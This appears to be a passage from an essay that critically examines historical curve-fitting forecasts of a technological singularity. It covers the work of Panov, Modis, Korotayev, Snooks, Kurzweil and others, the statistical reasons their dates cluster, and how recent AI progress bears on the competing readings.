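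At the earlier rate, the last gap would have been 20 years, which would put a milestone around 1970. Modis's next milestone after the group that includes the transistor was instead the Internet and the human genome, dated 1995. If he had counted the microprocessor of 1971 or the Moon landing of 1969, the slowdown would have disappeared. His result also has the strange implication that the universe is about halfway through its life, which is a reason to doubt that the list measures the universe's complexity.

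In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis made a broader objection that does not depend on the list. He argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve. But Kurzweil's law already assumes that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new technology then replaces it. Modis is surely right that there is some ceiling, but we can't tell from his argument whether it lies just above human intelligence or far beyond it. Vinge's event requires only that the ceiling be high enough for machines to become much cleverer than people.

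Modis updated his analysis in 2020 and still put the peak around 2000. This has become harder to defend because METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, which would mean that change is accelerating in the field Vinge's argument is about.

### Snooks's waves

Graeme Snooks, an economist at the Australian National University, also found steady acceleration but did not derive a date from it. In *The Dynamic Society* (1996), he described the history of life as a series of great waves of expansion, first biological and later technological. Each lasted about a third as long as the one before.

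Such a series converges on a finite date, as Panov's does, so Snooks could have calculated a singularity date, but Korotayev confirms that Snooks never tried.

Snooks was more interested in the cause of the acceleration. In his theory, living things use a few basic strategies to survive and prosper with scarce resources. Human societies can multiply and spread into new land, conquer their neighbours, trade, or develop new technology. Each strategy brings smaller returns the longer a society relies on it, and a society that fails to find another declines. Sometimes a whole way of using resources reaches its limits, as hunting and gathering did before farming. A breakthrough then starts a new wave, which moves faster because it builds on what earlier waves achieved.

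Snooks expected industrial technology to exhaust its potential in the same way and a "Solar Revolution" to follow this century. He saw this as the next in a series of revolutions that includes farming and industry, so he expected the historical pattern to continue, while Panov expected it to change.

In 2020 Snooks criticised the idea of a singularity directly in a book chapter. The question in the chapter's title is whether the singularity is a scientific concept or "the construct of metaphysical historicism", where historicism is the belief that history follows a course we can discover and project forward. Snooks objected that people who predict a singularity extend a pattern without a theory of what produces it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on Panov's curve, which Panov himself called a description. It is less fair to Vinge, who proposed a definite cause, machines that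 design better machines. Snooks has a theory, but it doesn't give a forecast that anyone can check, because it doesn't say when one wave must end and the next begin.

| Author | What they measured | Curve | Date | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) | World population, AD 1–1958 | Hyperbola | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years | Disastrous crowding unless birth rates fall |
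| Vinge (1993) | Trend in computer hardware | None fitted | 2005–2030 | Superhuman intelligence, then an unpredictable future |
| Snooks (1996) | Lengths of waves of life and technology | Each wave a third as long as the last | None | A new technological revolution |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Computing power and progress in brain science | Exponential | 2029 | Human-level AI |
| Modis (2002) | Gaps between 28 milestones | S-curve | Peak around 2000 | Slower change |
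| Panov (2003–2005) | Gaps between 19 phase transitions | Shrinking series, a hyperbola in calendar time | 2004 ± 15 years | The end of a four-billion-year pattern |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Price of computing | Exponential | 2045 | Machines with a billion times the capacity of all human brains |

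## Whether the closeness of the dates is evidence

Several of these dates fall close together, and some writers believe this can't be an accident. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, wrote that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, working independently with different sources and mathematics, had all arrived at the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev corrected him, pointing out that Snooks never calculated an end date, Kurzweil thought his curve was exponential, and Panov's date was 2004.

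Panov made a better version of the argument in 2015. He set his own date beside von Foerster's 2026 and Vinge's forecast, and concluded that we must take the singularity seriously because such different arguments point to almost the same time. This reasoning has four premises:

1. The dates agree.
2. The authors reached them independently.
3. The curves fit the data too well for chance.
4. The dates all refer to the same event.

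### Korotayev's re-analysis

The best evidence for the argument comes from Korotayev, who started out as a sceptic with many complaints about how Panov and Modis had chosen and dated their events. In work that he published in 2018 and reissued in 2025, he analysed both lists in the same way. For each event he divided one by the number of years until the next event, which gives a rate of events per year. He then fitted the curve

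y = C/(t* − t)^β

where y is the rate, t is the date of the event, and C and β are constants. The curve is an ordinary hyperbola if β is 1. He chose the value of t* that brought the curve closest to the points.

| | Panov's list | Modis's list |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity date t* | 2027 | 2029 |
| Exponent β | 1.01 | 1.003 |
| Constant C | 1.886 | 2.054 |
| R² | 0.999 | 0.999 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. An exponential curve fitted to Modis's list had an R² of only 0.28. Von Foerster's population formula has an exponent of 0.99 and a singularity date of 2026.87, so the curves for three sets of data were almost the same. Korotayev concluded that a simple mathematical law describes the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years.

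He was more cautious about the dates. In a footnote he advised against taking their closeness too seriously, since "there is a very high degree of coincidence here".

### Whether the dates agree

Panov's range of 2004 ± 15, or 1989 to 2019, excludes von Foerster's 2026.87, Korotayev's 2029 and Kurzweil's 2045, and it ends before von Foerster's own range begins. Panov may have meant the 15 years as a standard error, not as an outer limit. Von Foerster's date would then be only one and a half standard errors away, which is no real conflict, but almost any date from the mid-1970s to the mid-2030s would also count as agreement.

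The range in Panov's Russian article, 2000 to 2030, includes 2026.87 and 2029. But Korotayev calculated 2027 from the list in that same article, from which Panov had calculated 2015. Their two methods therefore gave dates 12 years apart for the same list. Korotayev's method gave dates only two years apart for two different lists.

People who compare the dates also tend to leave out the ones that don't match. Korotayev mentions several of these. The American historian Henry Adams made two versions of a calculation in 1909, which gave 1921 and 2025. Rein Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, calculated a date from world economic output, and the Russian scholar Sergey Grinchenko used milestones of evolution. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used breakthroughs in computing since 1623. Each came about twice as fast as the last,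 and he expected the series to converge between 2030 and 2040. Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* ("Big History and the singularity as metaphors, hypotheses and a forecast"), says that even world population gives a later date if the data start around 5000 BC.

| Author of the calculation | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
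| Grinchenko | Milestones of evolution | 1981 |
| Panov | Phase transitions | 2004 or 2015 |
| Taagepera | World economic output | 2005 |
| Von Foerster | World population, AD 1–1958 | 2026.87 |
| Korotayev | Panov's and Modis's lists | 2027 and 2029 |
| Schmidhuber | Breakthroughs in computing | 2030–2040 |
| Tsirel | World population from about 5000 BC | 2040–2070 |
| Probably Panov | Human history alone | 2064 |

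The dates span about 150 years, or about 90 without Adams's first result. The way such calculations work explains why none of the dates lies several centuries ahead.

### Why the last few events decide the date

Moving t* from 2004 to 2029 puts every event on Panov's list 25 years further from it. This makes no visible difference for the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, but for the information revolution of 1950 the distance grows by almost half, from 54 years to 79. The choice of t* therefore depends almost entirely on the modern events, even though the biological ones span four billion years.

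We can see this from a shortcut. If each interval is α times shorter than the one before, then

t* = last event + last interval/(α − 1)

For Panov's Russian list, which ends with the 41-year interval from 1950 to 1991, this gives 2016 with his α of 2.67, 2032 with an α of 2, and 2005 with an α of 4. Any list that ends with two events from recent decades will give a date in the near past or near future at any plausible rate of acceleration.

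### Whether the calculations were independent

Korotayev argues carefully that Panov and Modis worked independently. Neither knew about the other's list, and Panov first read Modis's 2002 article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis used Western sources in English. Panov's Russian article relied on 30 works, including 18 by Russian scientists and nine translated into Russian. The two men had no source in common. Their lists also match poorly over long stretches. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, mostly with different names and dates.

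But those differences hardly affect t*, because the lists are nearly the same at the recent end. Both have an event in 1950 and then only one more, which Panov dates to 1991 and Modis to 1995. The last intervals are 41 and 45 years, so similar end dates were likely however much Panov and Modis disagreed about the apes.

Von Foerster's date looks like the most independent of the three because he counted people instead of events, but it may still be linked to Panov's. Panov took some of his historical periods from Kapitza, who, as Trubitsyn's 2023 critique explains, tied them to a hyperbolic model of population. Each period contains the lives of about nine or ten billion people, so the periods get shorter as the population grows. Panov's list may therefore partly reflect the population curve, though it is hard to say how much, because he also used Diakonov's periods.

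Korotayev sees population growth and the acceleration of evolution as two sides of one process. If he is right, the curves are similar because they have a common cause. But population stopped following its curve decades ago, so a common cause would also be a reason to expect the other curve to stop fitting.

Vinge's forecast is not based on Panov's list and is the most independent item in the comparison. However, his window spans 25 years, so other dates can easily fall within it.

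### What the good fit shows

Almost any list of this kind will produce an exponent close to 1, so finding one is not much of a discovery. Suppose a historian chooses two or three events from the period between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, two or three from the period between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and so on. Each period is ten times shorter than the one before but has about as many events, so the rate of events is about ten times higher. A rate that rises tenfold whenever the time left falls tenfold follows a hyperbola with β equal to 1. Panov's list has about 2.3 events per tenfold step, and a different number would change C but not β.

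Tsirel derived this result algebraically and also tested it on random lists. In one list, the ratio between neighbouring intervals varied from 1.26 to 13.86, but the exponent and the quality of the fit hardly changed. In another, some intervals even got longer towards the present, but the exponent stayed very close to 1 and the fit became only slightly worse. When he made the ratio shrink towards the present, the exponent changed to 1.15, and the curve still fitted very well.

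R² is also high because both plotted quantities depend on the same interval. The rate at each event is one divided by the interval that follows it, and the time left before t* is that interval plus all the later ones. In Panov's series, the interval after each event makes up about 63% of the time left, so the graph comes close to plotting a quantity against itself.

The fit also doesn't single out a date. If we repeat Korotayev's calculation on Panov's list with t* fixed at 2004, 2027 or 2064, R² is about 0.999 each time, differing only in the fourth decimal place. The exponential curve's R² of 0.28 shows that the rate of events on these lists doesn't grow by a constant percentage per year, but it doesn't show that the hyperbola is a law of nature, because an exponential will always be a poor fit for a list with a steady number of events per tenfold step.

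Population data don't have this problem, because using them doesn't require choosing which events count as turning points. But Tsirel shows that a hyperbola is very flexible with population data too. He invented three alternative histories, in which industrialisation began in ancient Rome, in Song China, or in Japan in the third millennium. World population reaches its actual 1800 level by the year 600 in the Roman version, and only in 2150 in the Japanese one. Hyperbolas fitted these histories as well as the real one, with an R² of 0.982 to 0.987, compared with 0.982 for the population data that Kremer used. Tsirel joined his invented figures with smooth curves, which helps the fit. Even so, a good fit is no evidence that history had to reach its singularity in this century rather than a thousand years earlier.

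### Stopping the series early

A fairer test is to calculate what date Panov's series would have given in the past. The table shows the dates the shortcut gives for his list as it stood after each event, with α fixed at 2.67 and the first states dated to 3500 BC.

| Last event included | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 750 BC, Iron Age empires | AD 897 |
| AD 500, Middle Ages | 1248 |
| 1500, printing and manufacture | 2099 |
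| 1830, steam and electricity | 2028 |
| 1950, information revolution | 2022 |
| 1991, globalisation | 2016 |

The last three rows are the best support for Panov. The date moved by only 12 years between 1830 and 1991, although the time left fell from almost 200 years to 25. The recent intervals on his list shrink at close to the average rate for the whole series.

The earlier rows are much worse. The first two dates passed many centuries ago without a break in history, and the third is 71 years later than the fourth. The test also makes the method look better than it is, because nobody in 1830 knew the value of α that Panov later obtained from the full list, or which events he would choose. If we replace the events of 1991 with the microprocessor of 1971, the series ends in 1984.

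### The choice of events

Trubitsyn believes that such arbitrary choices account for most of the curve's precision. He asks whether the start of the Middle Ages, the computer and the end of the Cold War belong in the same series as the origin of life. The fall of Rome and the rise of Islam had little effect even on China, let alone the Americas. He suspects Panov of "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own time is exceptional.

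Panov answers that he had criteria, taken from Nazaretyan. In a letter that Tsirel quotes, he insists that the dominant system must itself have caused the crisis, "and not some random meteorite". He adds that the formerly dominant system must survive in a smaller role, as hunting did after farming arrived. Tsirel admires these criteria but doubts that the events meet them. In every case, it is at best a plausible hypothesis that the dominant system caused the crisis. James Watt's steam engine, for example, was a response to a shortage of wood in England and the inefficiency of older pumps, which hardly amounted to a crisis of world civilisation.

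Tsirel suspects that Panov unconsciously followed a different rule. In his view, we confidently place two things in different size classes only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times as big as the other, and geologists use similar steps to rank blocks of the Earth's crust. This is speculative, but it would explain why Panov, Snooks and Kapitza all found ratios between 2.5 and 3.

Memory might produce the same pattern. Schmidhuber also listed turning points in human history, and asked whether they only seem to accelerate because of how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), where such a list seems to converge around 2040, he suggested that people and history books give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. That would produce the same number of events in each tenfold step back in time, and hence a hyperbola that ends near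 the historian's own time, whatever the century. He thought this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

Critics of Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart noticed the same bias towards the present. The blogger Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), extended the line and found that the Singularity should be imminent, not 40 years away. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Technium*, his online book, that any chart with two logarithmic scales will show a singularity "now". Kurzweil told Drum that extending such a chart isn't valid. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told Kelly that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. With these replies, Kurzweil defends his forecast but gives up the chart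 as evidence for a date.

Acceleration can be real even if the memory objection is right. Population grew faster and faster until the 1960s, and Tsirel thinks it would be strange to claim that society changed no faster in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than in the late Stone Age. He argues that lists exaggerate the acceleration because authors give small recent changes, such as new families and species, the same weight as the appearance of kingdoms of life.

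Tsirel compares the lists with the standard geological time scale, which geologists drew up mainly from fossils. Its periods stay about the same length from the Cambrian to the Jurassic, then get shorter from the Cretaceous to the present. Tsirel doesn't insist that this scale measures evolution better than Panov's list, but the scale does show that specialists who weren't looking for acceleration can divide the same past quite differently.

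Modis tried to reduce the bias by combining many people's lists. For a new analysis in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT. Using many sources reduces the effect of one author's quirks, but not of a bias that most people share, and ChatGPT may share it too because it was trained on what people wrote.

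### Whether the dates point to one event

Nazaretyan expected a turning point as important as the origin of life. He also used the curve to reject outside causes for past catastrophes, including the extinction of the dinosaurs. He argued that asteroids and volcanoes strike at random, whereas the transitions seem to have followed a schedule. Tsirel's random lists undermine this argument because they fit the curve too.

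Korotayev thinks t* more probably indicates an inflection point, after which evolution slows down for a long time. He bases this on population, which stopped following its hyperbola several decades before the singularity date, and he dates the turn in both population and world economic output to 1973. He also cites research that finds a slowdown in technology. But a hyperbola has no inflection point, so this reading depends on the analogy with population. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which is no reason for machines to improve more slowly.

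Nazaretyan thinks the date marks a leap comparable to the origin of life, while Korotayev thinks the same date marks the start of a long slowdown. Vinge's event is compatible with Nazaretyan's reading but not with Korotayev's.

Recent progress in AI favours Vinge. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes him and identifies that threshold as the point at which a system can improve itself without human help. Whether or not AI has crossed it, METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research is direct evidence for the mechanism Vinge described, and makes a general slowdown of technology seem less likely.

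The same progress gives Panov's curve little support. Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. If we add it to Panov's Russian list, the latest interval is 32 years. His ratio requires about 15, which would have put the next transition in 2006. Adding it would also move the singularity date from 2016 to 2042. Korotayev's version of the curve, which ends in 2027, requires transitions around 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025. We could probably find a candidate for each, but only by counting ever smaller changes, which the critics say these lists already include.

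AI is also a problem for Modis's forecast. His earlier work put the next milestone around 2033, so by his own count AI came ten years early. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, and the interval before that was 45 years, although he had expected change to slow. He still places the peak of complexity around the present and expects the next comparable milestone in about 2050.

If AI starts to improve itself rapidly in 2027, it will do so in the year that Korotayev calculated from Panov's list. But neither man's calculation contains any information about AI, and a nuclear war or a lasting slump in science in 2027 would match the curve just as well.
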